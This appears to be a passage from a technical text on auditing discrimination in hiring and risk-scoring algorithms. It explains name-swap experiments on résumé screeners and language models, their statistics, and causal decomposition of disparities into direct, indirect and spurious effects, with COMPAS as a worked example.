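Evidence of bias from records of real people is always open to dispute, because people who differ in race or sex usually differ in other ways too. An investigator who can choose the inputs can test for bias more directly by submitting the same case twice, changing only the part that reveals the person's group, and checking whether the output changes. This *input-swap test* doesn't require data on later outcomes or a list of variables to control for, because both versions have the same qualifications.

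A test of software that screens résumés has six steps:

1. Choose realistic résumés and job descriptions. Some candidates should be borderline, because a model that accepts or rejects everyone can't show a difference.
2. Make versions of each résumé that differ only in the group signal, such as the first name.
3. Assign the signal at random if each résumé will carry only one name, so that neither group gets the stronger résumés except by chance. If the software will see both versions side by side, vary their order.
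4. Hold everything else fixed, including the instructions, the layout and the version of the software.
5. If the same input can produce different outputs, submit each version several times and average the results.
6. Subtract one version's output from the other's within each pair, then test whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce.

### Job applications to employers

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered this method in the 1970s to study how sellers and landlords treated minority home buyers and renters. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a later study in which 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships. They followed a script, wore similar clothes and arrived in similar rented cars. Dealers' final offers to Black men were still about $1,100 higher than those to white men.

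Two written applications are easier to match than two people. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fake résumés with names that sounded white (Emily, Greg) or Black (Lakisha, Jamal). Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, about the same advantage as eight more years of experience.

The largest study of this kind is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022). They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies, aiming for 125 entry-level jobs at each, every one in a different county. These are the applications that Bommasani and colleagues later compared with the pymetrics data. They planned to send four pairs of applications for each job, usually a day or two apart to avoid making the employer suspicious. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other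 a distinctively white one. A first name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of people with that name were of one race.

The researchers also randomised the applicants' sex, age and education, and gave everyone relevant work experience and a high school near the job. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjusting for the other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, far too large to attribute to chance. The gap varied between companies, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly flag no more than about one of them.

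Because Kline and colleagues assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap. But the experiment tested each company's whole hiring process, including any software and the people who read its recommendations. The gaps varied little between the outside firms that ran the employers' hiring websites, so the researchers doubted that screening algorithms caused the differences between companies.

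Testing one job opening is much harder, because an employer will notice hundreds of similar applications. Kline and Walters estimated in *Reasonable Doubt* that 17% of employers in one experiment discriminated by race. Sending ten applications to each job would detect only 7–10% of the discriminatory jobs if the false-alarm rate had to stay below 0.2%.

### Running the same case both ways

Software that keeps no memory of earlier cases can score exactly the same résumé under both names as many times as the investigator likes, which no employer can do. This makes the comparison much more precise, because résumé quality is the same within each pair.

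Suppose an investigator submits each of 1,000 résumés to a screener twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B.

| | Recommended with B's name | Rejected with B's name |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended with A's name | 480 | 40 |
| Rejected with A's name | 20 | 460 |

The screener recommends 52% of the résumés under A's names and 50% under B's. If the investigator treated these as 2,000 separate applicants, the pooled z-test would give about 0.89, which is nowhere near significant. But only the 60 résumés whose result changed carry information about the name. *McNemar's test* compares the two kinds of change:

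z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

Here b is 40 and c is 20, so z is 20 ÷ √60, or about 2.58. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in a hundred tests. If the software produces scores, the investigator divides the average difference within pairs by its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly* (2026) applied this kind of analysis to 13 large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to write responses to instructions. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, recommended only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. It recommended men 1.92 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.71 to 2.13). Those figures imply about 48,000 pairs, so the model gave both versions the same answer roughly 95% of the time. An effect that small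 would be hard to find in ordinary hiring records.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes a team whose impact ratios showed some disparities but were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The researchers therefore changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts.

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so identical inputs can produce different outputs. In *Humanless Resources*, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms and found that identical CVs received different scores on repeated attempts. Random variation doesn't favour either group, but it can hide a small effect. Investigators can reduce it by averaging repeated queries or by setting the model's *temperature*, which controls this randomness, to zero. They can also submit the same version twice to see how often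 the result changes without any swap.

A thousand queries about one résumé can establish how the model treats that résumé, but they reveal little about how it treats others. So the significance test has to group repeated queries and variants of the same résumé into one cluster.

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so a preference for one CV's content would cancel out. All the models favoured the female names. In the version published in 2026, Rozado notes that the order of the CVs, their length and how common a name is can also affect the choice.

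### Opposite effects in different occupations

Experiments on language models have had conflicting results about which groups benefit. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly*, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) covered 177 occupations. Its first version, which tested 27 models, found advantages for female and Black candidates and disadvantages for disabled ones.

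By contrast, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found that salary advice favored men. Stating that a candidate was male raised the recommended salary by an average of $2,408. When names indicated gender instead, all four models tested recommended more for men, by $1,594 to $15,915.

*Automating inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in *PNAS* in November 2026, suggests that part of the disagreement comes from averaging over different jobs. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes the study's design. Six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model per occupation. The researchers randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the instructions, then had models score the résumés. Averaged over all occupations, the gap between men's and women's scores was close to zero.

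Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that the gap between women's and men's average scores varied by occupation. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where no more than 10% of workers are women, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80% of the jobs. In a simulation of shortlisting, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to be shortlisted. A small difference in scores can have a larger effect on selection when many candidates are close to the cutoff.

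The study also separated two ways that gender could affect a score. The models scored a résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender. The wording that the models had chosen for women and men also affected the scores. A test that started with finished résumés would have found only the first effect, but a woman who used a model to write her application could be exposed to both.

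In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School says these opposite effects explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. That is plausible, since a study that samples more nursing jobs than engineering jobs would tend to find an advantage for women. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the studies also used different models, tasks and signals. Carrasco Farré concludes that auditors should test each occupation separately.

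Other experiments have found the same pattern. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) built more than 14,000 CVs representative of the Mexican labour market and changed only the name and stated gender. Women applying to be truck drivers scored higher when presented as men, while men applying for nursing or primary teaching scored higher when presented as women. Effects can also cancel between overlapping groups. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports on five models that favoured female candidates but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications.

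An average gap of zero can hide bias in opposite directions. In the experiment on human employers at 108 companies, male and female applicants were equally likely to hear back overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The standard deviation of the gender gap across companies was 2.7 percentage points, larger than the average racial gap.

To measure this kind of variation, an analyst has to remove the part that chance produces:

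variance of the true gaps ≈ variance of the estimated gaps − average squared standard error

For example, each company received an average of about 775 applications, roughly half of them with female names. At a contact rate of 24%, each company's estimated gender gap would have a standard error of about 3.1 points (ignoring any similarity between applications to the same job). If the estimated gaps had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, the true gaps would have a standard deviation of about √(4.1² − 3.1²), or 2.7 points. Because each estimate's standard error is larger than this spread in the true gaps, it is easier to prove that some companies discriminate than to say which ones. Kline and colleagues could confidently identify only one company that discriminated against men, and none that discriminated against women.

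Before running the test, an investigator should choose how to divide the data, for instance by the share of women in each occupation. Trying many divisions afterwards creates the same multiple-testing problem as in the pymetrics study.

### Cultural markers in anonymised résumés

A name-swap test can still be relevant when employers remove names from applications, as many do, because other details can reveal the same information. In the Bocconi study, a classifier identified the intended gender of 81% of the résumés after the researchers had removed names, pronouns and other direct references. According to Antipov, models more often described women as friendly and willing to help colleagues or take on extra duties.

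*Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) counted words associated with ambition or cooperation in German résumés written by language models, and found no broad difference between men's and women's. This is compatible with the classifier result, because a classifier can use any pattern in the text, while a word count covers only the words on its list. The two studies also covered different languages.

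Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether models respond to details that remain after anonymisation. They generated one résumé for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore, with small weaknesses so that scores could go up as well as down. They then added a section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version might list Mandarin and building custom PCs, and another might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque. They made five variations of each résumé for each of eight groups, combining two genders with four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian), which gave 4,100 résumés including the 100 originals.

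The researchers first checked that the signals worked by asking models to guess each candidate's group. They graded the guesses with the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken identifications. The models scored at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender.

Removing the markers one kind at a time showed which ones revealed ethnicity and gender. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity almost perfectly but revealed nothing about gender. For one model, the F1 score for gender rose from 0.47 with languages only to 0.77 after adding activities, 0.86 after adding volunteering and 0.98 after adding hobbies, which is nearly as good as with a name.

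This proves that the models could infer a candidate's group, but not that the group affected their decisions. To test that, Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each résumé with the original, in both orders, and separately score every résumé from 1 to 100. In the direct comparisons, Chinese men had an average rank of 1.3 out of the eight groups, and Indian candidates ranked lowest. When the models scored candidates separately, Malay women ranked lowest. The best- and worst-placed groups differed by an average of 6 to 7 percentage points in how often they won a comparison or had a résumé among the top scorers for a job.

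Asking a model to explain its decision did not reliably reduce the disparity. The disparity fell for some models but rose slightly on average, and the change was not statistically significant.

The comparisons between groups are stronger evidence than the comparisons with the original résumés. The originals had no section on languages and hobbies, so a model might favor the longer version only because it contained more information. A hobby may also be relevant to the job. For example, a robotics club could suggest technical skill, which would make it a legitimate predictor for some positions.

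Tan and colleagues offer two answers. First, the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. Second, when only the stated language changed, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models tested. This rules out an effect of hobbies, but an employer might still value Mandarin for dealing with customers, even if the advertisement doesn't mention it, because about three quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese.

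The markers were also deliberately stereotypical. The results show that the models are vulnerable to such signals, but they can't be used to estimate how much discrimination real applicants face.

### Biases learned from feedback

Most of these experiments test for associations that a model has already learned. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago tested whether models would form new ones. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how they gave 15 language models a hiring game that psychologists had previously used with people. The candidates belonged to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki.

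*AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见* (快刀青衣, 2026) describes a hiring game with 20 kinds of job and 40 rounds. In each round, the model filled one vacancy from four candidates, one from each group, and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every group had a 90% chance of success in every job, though the model did not know this. The researchers repeated each setup 30 times.

The models soon began assigning different groups to different kinds of work. In one example, an Aima candidate failed as a teacher. The model predicted that the Aima might suit manual work and hired one to collect rubbish. The hire succeeded. The model treated this as confirmation and chose a Reku candidate for the next vacancy, for a doctor. An index of how strongly the groups were separated by occupation averaged 1.39 for the models and 0.84 for human players.

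The study explains this as a trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A player can explore by trying a group with no record in a job, which may teach the player something, or exploit by staying with a group that has already succeeded. The models explored too little. Within a model family, newer and larger models tended to produce stronger stereotypes, possibly because they draw more precise conclusions from a few early results.

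The game has a simple version of the selective labels problem. If the model stops hiring from a group after one early failure, it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Its employer wouldn't notice a drop in performance either, because every group succeeds 90% of the time, so the most segregated hiring pattern has the same expected success rate as a random one.

This is good evidence that feedback can create a bias without any real difference between groups. Stereotypes in the training data are an unlikely explanation, because the groups were invented and the direction of the bias varied between runs. A simple input-swap test would probably find nothing before the first round. Nearly every run ended in a bias, but the test's average result over many completed runs might also be close to zero, because biases in opposite directions can cancel out.

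An investigator would instead need to save the model's history at a given point, swap the groups of the next candidates and measure the effect in that run. Swapping the groups within the history would then test the cause. If moving an early failure from the Aima to the Reku reversed the model's preference, the feedback would be the cause.

It is less clear how often this happens in real hiring. Employers usually wait months to learn how a new employee has performed, and real applicants' qualifications may leave less room for guesses about their group. Many screening models also don't receive the results of their recommendations. The risk is greatest when a system keeps a record of past hires or developers retrain it on them.

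### What else a name may signal

If randomly swapping a name changes the output, the output depends on that name. Kline and colleagues point out that an employer whose decisions depend on the race or sex it perceives has committed disparate treatment, whatever its motive. They are unsure whether a name-swapping experiment would be enough on its own to win a case.

The names Lakisha and Emily suggest different races, but they may also differ in the social class, age or region they suggest, or in how familiar they are, so it can still be hard to tell what the name conveyed. Several designs can separate these factors.

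One way to check whether employers are responding to the class a name suggests, rather than to race or sex, is to use many names for each group and test whether results differ between names in the same group. If employers were responding to class, Black names associated with richer families should do better than those associated with poorer ones. The experiment on 108 companies used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, and found no significant differences between names within any group (p = 0.24). This supports the view that employers were mainly responding to race and sex. Class could still have a small effect, because each first name appeared on only about 1,100 applications, so its contact rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

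The investigator can also state the other characteristics openly. If every résumé gives a graduation date and a local school, the name has less effect on what a reader assumes about the applicant's age or region. Another option is to vary those characteristics independently of the name. Kline and colleagues assigned graduation dates at random and found that applicants who appeared to be over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hear back. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa changed age alone in a separate test.

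To test class directly, an investigator could choose four sets of names, white and Black, each associated with richer and poorer families:

| | Richer-family names | Poorer-family names |
|---|---|---|
| White names | 60% | 54% |
| Black names | 57% | 51% |

In this invented example, the race effect is three percentage points at both class levels, and the class effect is six points for both races. Someone who compared only the richer white names with the poorer Black names would find a nine-point gap and might attribute all of it to race.

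Swaps within a group are a useful control. If replacing Emily with another common white name changes the output as often as replacing it with Lakisha does, the model may be responding to small text changes in general.

Investigators can also use faces instead of names. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changed only the face in photographs and asked models that accept images to recommend salaries. Race and gender both affected the recommendations, but the direction of the effects varied by model and occupation. A face isn't directly linked to parents' income as a first name is, but it can suggest age, health or attractiveness, so investigators need to control for those traits.

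Results can depend on which kind of signal is used. When the Bocconi researchers used names instead of stating the applicant's gender, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite. Philosophers object more fundamentally that changing a name or a face does not amount to changing a person's race.

### When the swap has no effect

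If the test was large and the confidence interval is narrow, a result near zero is strong evidence that the signal had little average effect, but only for that signal in those inputs. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly*, GPT-5.4-mini favoured men by 0.11 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. One could reasonably conclude that first names made little difference to its average decision about those résumés.

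The model could still select fewer women from a real pool of applicants. In the invented screen that rewards team sports, for example, the gap between the groups would remain even though swapping the names changes nothing. *Testing discrimination in practice* makes a similar point about résumé experiments on employers. These experiments usually keep neighbourhood and other proxies the same within each pair, so they probably underestimate how much irrelevant characteristics affect real applicants.

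An investigator can swap a suspected proxy directly, as Tan and colleagues did with languages and hobbies, but needs some idea of which features to test. The proxy may also be a legitimate reason for the output to differ, which a name almost never is.

A model that treats résumés with different names alike in a short, simple prompt may stop doing so once the prompt includes a realistic description of the company. Testing only very strong or very weak candidates can also hide an effect, because a name is unlikely to change a decision that isn't close. A test that uses the employer's own job descriptions and applicants near its usual cutoff is therefore more informative than a larger test that uses generic job descriptions.

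## Splitting a disparity by causal pathway

An input-swap test measures the effect of one signal, but not how much that signal contributes to a disparity in real decisions. A causal decomposition starts from the disparity in ordinary records and divides it among the pathways that could have produced it. This requires no experiment, but the analyst has to assume which variables cause which.

### The standard fairness model

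Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, introduced the *standard fairness model*, a causal diagram in which every variable has one of four roles:

- X is the protected attribute.
- Z stands for the confounders.
- W stands for the mediators.
- Y is the output.

The diagram has three kinds of route between X and Y. The direct route is a single arrow from X to Y. The indirect route runs from X through W to Y. The spurious route runs through Z, which is associated with X and affects Y either directly or through W. In the Berkeley admissions figures, X would be sex, W would be choice of department, and Y would be admission.

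The model is popular because the analyst has to decide only which variables are mediators and which are confounders, not how the mediators affect one another.

### Three effects that add up to the disparity

Call the groups A and B, where B is the disadvantaged one. The decomposition uses two selection rates that nobody can observe directly:

- P(Y_A | B) is the rate that members of B would have if they had belonged to A. Their mediators would change accordingly.
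- P(Y_A,W_B | B) is the rate that members of B would have if the algorithm treated them as members of A but their mediators stayed as they are.

Zhang and Bareinboim define the *counterfactual spurious, indirect and direct effects* as differences between these rates and the recorded ones:

SE = P(Y_A | B) − P(Y | A)

IE = P(Y_A,W_B | B) − P(Y_A | B)

DE = P(Y_A,W_B | B) − P(Y | B)

The total disparity is then

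P(Y | B) − P(Y | A) = SE + IE − DE

The two hypothetical rates cancel out, so the formula holds for any algorithm. SE compares the two groups as if everyone had belonged to A, so any difference that remains comes from confounders. IE is the change in B's selection rate from having B's mediators instead of A's. DE is how much B's selection rate would rise if the algorithm treated B's members as members of A and nothing else about them changed. The formula subtracts DE because B does not actually receive this gain.

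Under the standard fairness model, an analyst can calculate all three from ordinary records. Each sum runs over every combination of mediators w and confounders z:

SE = Σ P(y | A, w, z) × P(w | A, z) × [P(z | B) − P(z | A)]

IE = Σ P(y | A, w, z) × [P(w | B, z) − P(w | A, z)] × P(z | B)

DE = Σ [P(y | A, w, z) − P(y | B, w, z)] × P(w | B, z) × P(z | B)

These formulas are valid only if the records include every important confounder, which is often doubtful.

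Earlier causal measures mostly left out the spurious route. Zhang and Bareinboim show why that matters with an imaginary company that hires only well-educated applicants, in a society where education makes people less religious. The company therefore hires fewer believers, and a believer sues. A test for direct or indirect effects of religion finds none, because religion doesn't affect the decision. In a simulation with 5,000 applicants, the formula correctly attributed the whole disparity to the spurious effect.

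Direct and indirect effects can also cancel out. In another of their simulations, each was about 80 percentage points but in opposite directions, so the total disparity was less than one point and comparing selection rates alone would not have revealed a problem.

### Working through the invented screen

Suppose that nothing confounds the relationship between group and recommendation in the invented hiring screen. Experience is the only mediator.

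| | Selection rate |
|---|---|
| Group A, as recorded | 60% |
| Group B, if its members had belonged to A | 60% |
| Group B, with its own mix of experience but A's selection rates | 50% |
| Group B, as recorded | 45% |

The first two rates are equal because there is no confounding. To get the third, the analyst applies A's selection rates to B's mix of experience. In group B, 40% of applicants have experience, so the rate is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. SE is therefore 0, IE is −10 points and DE is 5 points. Experience accounts for 10 points of the 15-point disparity, and the other 5 are direct.

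In this example, the split would be the same if the analyst applied B's selection rates to A's mix, because the software favours group A by five points at both levels of experience. If the software instead recommended 80% of group B's experienced applicants and 20% of the group's other applicants, the disparity would be 16 points. Using A's selection rates and B's mix, 6 of those points would be direct, but using B's selection rates and A's mix, only 4 would be. Both answers are correct. The first is what group B's applicants would gain under A's selection rates, and the second is what group A's applicants would lose under B's, so an analyst should choose one before seeing the results.

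#### Testing the direct part

The *Mantel-Haenszel test* checks whether the five-point direct effect could be due to chance. It compares the groups separately at each level of experience and then combines the comparisons. At each level, let n be the number of applicants, n_A and n_B the numbers from each group, and m the number recommended. If group made no difference, the expected number of recommendations for group A, and its variance, would be

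E = n_A × m ÷ n

V = n_A × n_B × m × (n − m) ÷ [n² × (n − 1)]

The software recommended 390 of the 500 applicants with experience, so E is 234 for group A. It actually recommended 240. Of the 500 without experience, it recommended 135, so E is 54, and it actually recommended 60. The variances are 20.6 and 23.7. The analyst adds up the differences and divides by the square root of the total variance:

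z = (6 + 6) ÷ √(20.6 + 23.7) ≈ 1.8

Chance would produce a result at least this extreme about 7% of the time. The z for the whole disparity was 4.75, so the same records can provide clear evidence that the groups' outputs differ but only weak evidence of a direct effect. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect is about −1 to 11 points. If the company screened another 1,000 applicants with the same results, the z for the direct effect would rise to about 2.5.

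The test can miss a direct effect that changes direction. If the software favoured group A among experienced applicants and group B among the others, the two differences could cancel out. An analyst should also compare the groups separately at each level of experience.

### What ends up in the direct part

A direct effect is the part of a disparity that remains after accounting for the chosen mediators and confounders, so it does not prove that the software used group membership. In the version of the screen that rewards team sports, adding sport as a mediator moves all five points from the direct effect to the indirect effect, even though the software is the same.

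The choice of variables can reverse the conclusion in real data too. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues describe FairMind, a program that calculates these effects, in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026). They used it twice on the Adult census data to find out why women were more likely than men to earn $50,000 or less.

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
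| Confounders | Education | Relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Weekly hours | Weekly hours, occupation |
| Total disparity | 19 points | 17 points |
| Main component | Direct effect, 16 points | Spurious effect, 17 points |

Berarducci and colleagues concluded from the second analysis that there was no substantial discrimination. That is hard to accept, because the relationship variable, which accounted for nearly all of the spurious effect, includes the categories "husband" and "wife". It partly records a person's sex, so treating it as a confounder can make a real effect of sex look spurious. Both analyses used the same arithmetic, so choosing between them requires knowing what the variables represent.

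FairMind can also divide an indirect effect among several mediators. It switches the mediators one at a time from one group's values to the other's and records how much the output changes at each step. In the second analysis, occupation accounted for about 0.8 points and hours for 0.3. The result can depend on the order of the steps, but Berarducci and colleagues prove that order makes no difference if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of one another among people with the same protected attribute and confounders.

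### Sorting mediators into qualifications and proxies

An employer may have a good reason to consider experience but not an applicant's postcode, and a single indirect effect combines the influence of both. A *path-specific effect* is the part of a disparity that runs through a chosen set of mediators. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) uses path-specific effects to test models that score résumés. It sorts the mediators into qualifications (education and years of experience) and proxies (name and address).

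Most experiments on résumé screeners assign names or other group signals at random. This isolates the effect of the signal but removes any effect that runs through qualifications, because men and women no longer differ in them. To measure both effects, Yu and colleagues built a dataset that keeps the relationships found in the US population.

#### How they built the résumés

PopResume contains 60,884 fictional applicants aged 18 to 44 in five occupations: nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. The researchers built it in four steps:

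1. They sampled real combinations of gender, race, age, state and education from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large census survey.
2. They estimated years of experience from a long-running study of US households.
3. They drew first names from official records for people of the same gender and age, and surnames from census figures for the same race.
4. They turned each profile into a résumé using fixed rules, with invented schools and employers.

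Four language models scored the résumés as text. Four vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, scored pictures of the same résumés, first without and then with a computer-generated photo of the applicant. Each model rated the applicant's suitability for the job from 0 to 100. Five occupations, three formats, four models per format and separate analyses of gender and race made 120 evaluations.

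#### The two indirect effects

Qualifications and proxies may affect each other, so there is no single correct order in which to change them. Yu and colleagues average over both orders. For gender, let S(q, r) be the average score when the model treats everyone as male, with qualifications typical of gender q and proxies typical of gender r. Using m for male and f for female, the effects are

qualification effect = ½ × {[S(m, m) − S(f, m)] + [S(m, f) − S(f, f)]}

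proxy effect = ½ × {[S(m, m) − S(m, f)] + [S(f, m) − S(f, f)]}

The two add up to S(m, m) − S(f, f), the whole indirect effect. Adding the direct effect gives the total effect. The total effect has no spurious part because it covers only the effect of gender itself, with age and race as confounders.

To estimate S(f, f) and the others, the researchers split the résumés into five parts and trained two kinds of model on four parts at a time. One kind predicts the score from the applicant's gender, mediators and confounders. The other estimates the probability that an applicant with given characteristics is male or female. The researchers used these probabilities to give more weight to, for example, men whose résumés resemble women's. The final estimate uses the weights to correct errors in the predicted scores. It is *doubly robust*, meaning it is still accurate if only one of the two kinds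 of model is good. The researchers repeated the calculation on 500 random resamples of the data to get confidence intervals.

#### Five patterns

The table gives one example of each pattern. A positive number favours men, and an asterisk marks an effect whose confidence interval includes zero.

| Pattern | Frequency | Example | Total | Direct | Proxies | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
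| Direct effect, though the résumé states neither gender nor race | 49 of 80 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants | 1.1 | 5.3 | −6.2 | 2.0 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel out | 6 of 120 | Mistral 7B, construction labourers | 0.2* | −2.4 | 2.4 | 0.2* |
| Only qualifications matter | 6 of 120 | Llama 3.1 8B, teachers | 1.0 | 0.1* | 0.1* | 0.8 |
| Only proxies matter | 6 of 120 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, nurses (with photo) | 0.3 | −0.1* | 0.6 | −0.2* |
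| Both proxies and qualifications matter | 53 of 120 | Llama 3.1 8B, software developers | 1.2 | −0.1* | −1.5 | 2.8 |

Splitting a disparity by pathway can reveal opposing effects that partly cancel out in the total. In the Llama result for software developers, men scored 1.2 points higher in total. According to the decomposition, they gained 2.8 points from their qualifications and lost 1.5 because of their names and addresses, so the total alone could be mistaken for a small bias in their favour.

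Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The largest increase was in InternVL2-8B's scores for construction labourers, where the direct advantage for men rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points. The image generator may also have varied hairstyles or glasses, so gender may not explain all of the increase.

#### How far to trust the split

The frequencies are weak evidence about the size of the effects because the samples are so large. In one race comparison, the proxy and qualification effects were each less than a hundredth of a point on the 100-point scale, but the evaluation still counts towards the fifth pattern.

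Yu and colleagues think the direct effects in the first pattern arose because the models inferred gender or race from the rest of the résumé and used it. But if a résumé does not state the applicant's gender, a model can respond to gender only through the words on the page, so two identical résumés would get the same average score whoever sent them. The direct effect should therefore be zero if the analysis includes a complete record of the résumé's contents.

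A likely explanation is that the analysis recorded the mediators too coarsely. It grouped first names as typically male, typically female or neutral, and reduced the states to four regions and education to three levels. A model that reads the actual name has more information than the category contains, and the calculation counts the effect of that extra information as direct. Names also predict gender so well that the data include few men with typically female names. This makes it hard to separate the effect of being male from the effect of having a male name, and may be why several of the largest direct effects are nearly cancelled by opposite proxy effects. In these cases, the total effect is more reliable than its division into direct and proxy effects.

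Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their method recovers a known bias. They suggest building models with a bias in one chosen pathway and checking whether the method finds it.

A mediator can be classed as a qualification and still be illegal for an employer to use. PopResume counts education as a qualification, but in *Griggs v. Duke Power* the Supreme Court held that the company's diploma requirement was illegal. Yu and colleagues present their sorting of mediators as one reasonable choice that could differ between countries and jobs. An auditor can move a variable from one list to the other and recalculate.

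### The pathways behind COMPAS scores

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) applies the standard fairness model to the Broward County data to find out how race affects COMPAS scores. It treats age and sex as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and charge severity as mediators. The table shows how many percentage points each pathway adds for non-white defendants compared with white ones, with 95% confidence intervals.

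| Pathway | Actual reoffending | COMPAS predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 |
| Indirect, through criminal record and charge | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 |

The three effects add up to about 8 points for reoffending and 17 for the predictions. Most of the excess in the predictions comes from the direct effect. Among defendants with similar records, charges, ages and sex, race made no detectable difference to reoffending, but COMPAS still rated non-white defendants as riskier.

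The evidence doesn't establish Plečko and Bareinboim's conclusion that the predictions clearly violate the ban on disparate treatment. ProPublica reported that a COMPAS score draws on 137 questions, none of them about race. Some are about family and friends, and the analysis had no data on the answers. Some or all of the six points could come through those answers, which would make the effect indirect. An indirect effect would still need a justification, but a lawyer would probably argue the case as disparate impact.

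#### Age and the spurious effect

In *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) split the spurious effect between age and sex. They compared the recorded rate for white defendants with what the rate would be if every defendant were white but the population's mix of ages and sexes stayed the same. The recorded rate was 2.6 points lower because white defendants differed from the others in age and sex.

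To divide the 2.6 points, the researchers replaced the confounders one at a time. They first gave white defendants the same balance of men and women as the whole population, without changing the ages within each sex, which accounted for 0.4 points. Replacing the ages as well accounted for the other 2.2 points, or about 85% of the spurious effect.

A court may use a result like this to narrow the argument. If it accepts age as a fair factor in predicting reoffending, it has accepted most of the spurious effect, and the lawyers can focus on criminal records and the unexplained direct effect. If it rejects age, removing sex from the model would hardly help.

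The order of replacement matters here too. If one confounder causes another, the cause has to be replaced first, because otherwise the records may not contain enough information to calculate the split.

### Deciding which pathways are a business necessity

*Statistical parity* means that an algorithm's predictions are the same on average for every group. Plečko and Bareinboim contrast it with predictive parity, a term they use broadly to include calibration. An algorithm can't satisfy both if the groups' outcome rates differ, so a developer seems to have to choose between two unrelated ideas of fairness.

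Plečko and Bareinboim argue that the two ideas are ends of a single scale. Instead of choosing between them, a court or regulator decides separately for each pathway whether using it is a business necessity. The test then has three steps:

1. Calculate the direct, indirect and spurious effects on the algorithm's predictions, and on the actual outcome.
2. For each pathway that is not a business necessity, check that the effect on the predictions is zero.
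3. For each pathway that is a business necessity, check that the effect on the predictions equals the effect on the actual outcome.

If no pathway is necessary, every effect must be zero, which gives statistical parity. If every pathway is necessary, the predictions must reproduce every difference in the real outcomes, which is the idea behind predictive parity. If only some pathways are necessary, the requirement falls between these two.

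Under the third step, an algorithm may use a permitted pathway only as much as the outcomes justify. Many discussions of business necessity leave out this limit. Even if a court accepts that an employer may use experience, that doesn't justify every disparity that runs through experience.

In the COMPAS example, the researchers imagine a court that allows only the spurious pathway, meaning age and sex. The COMPAS predictions fail the checks for direct and indirect effects but pass the check for the spurious effect, because 3.8 is not significantly different from 3.2 (p = 0.30). The researchers also adjust the data to remove the direct and indirect effects and train a new model, which passes all three checks.

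A more lenient court might also allow the use of criminal records. COMPAS could still have trouble with the third step, because the indirect effect was 7.7 points for the predictions and 5.1 for reoffending, and the confidence intervals barely overlapped.

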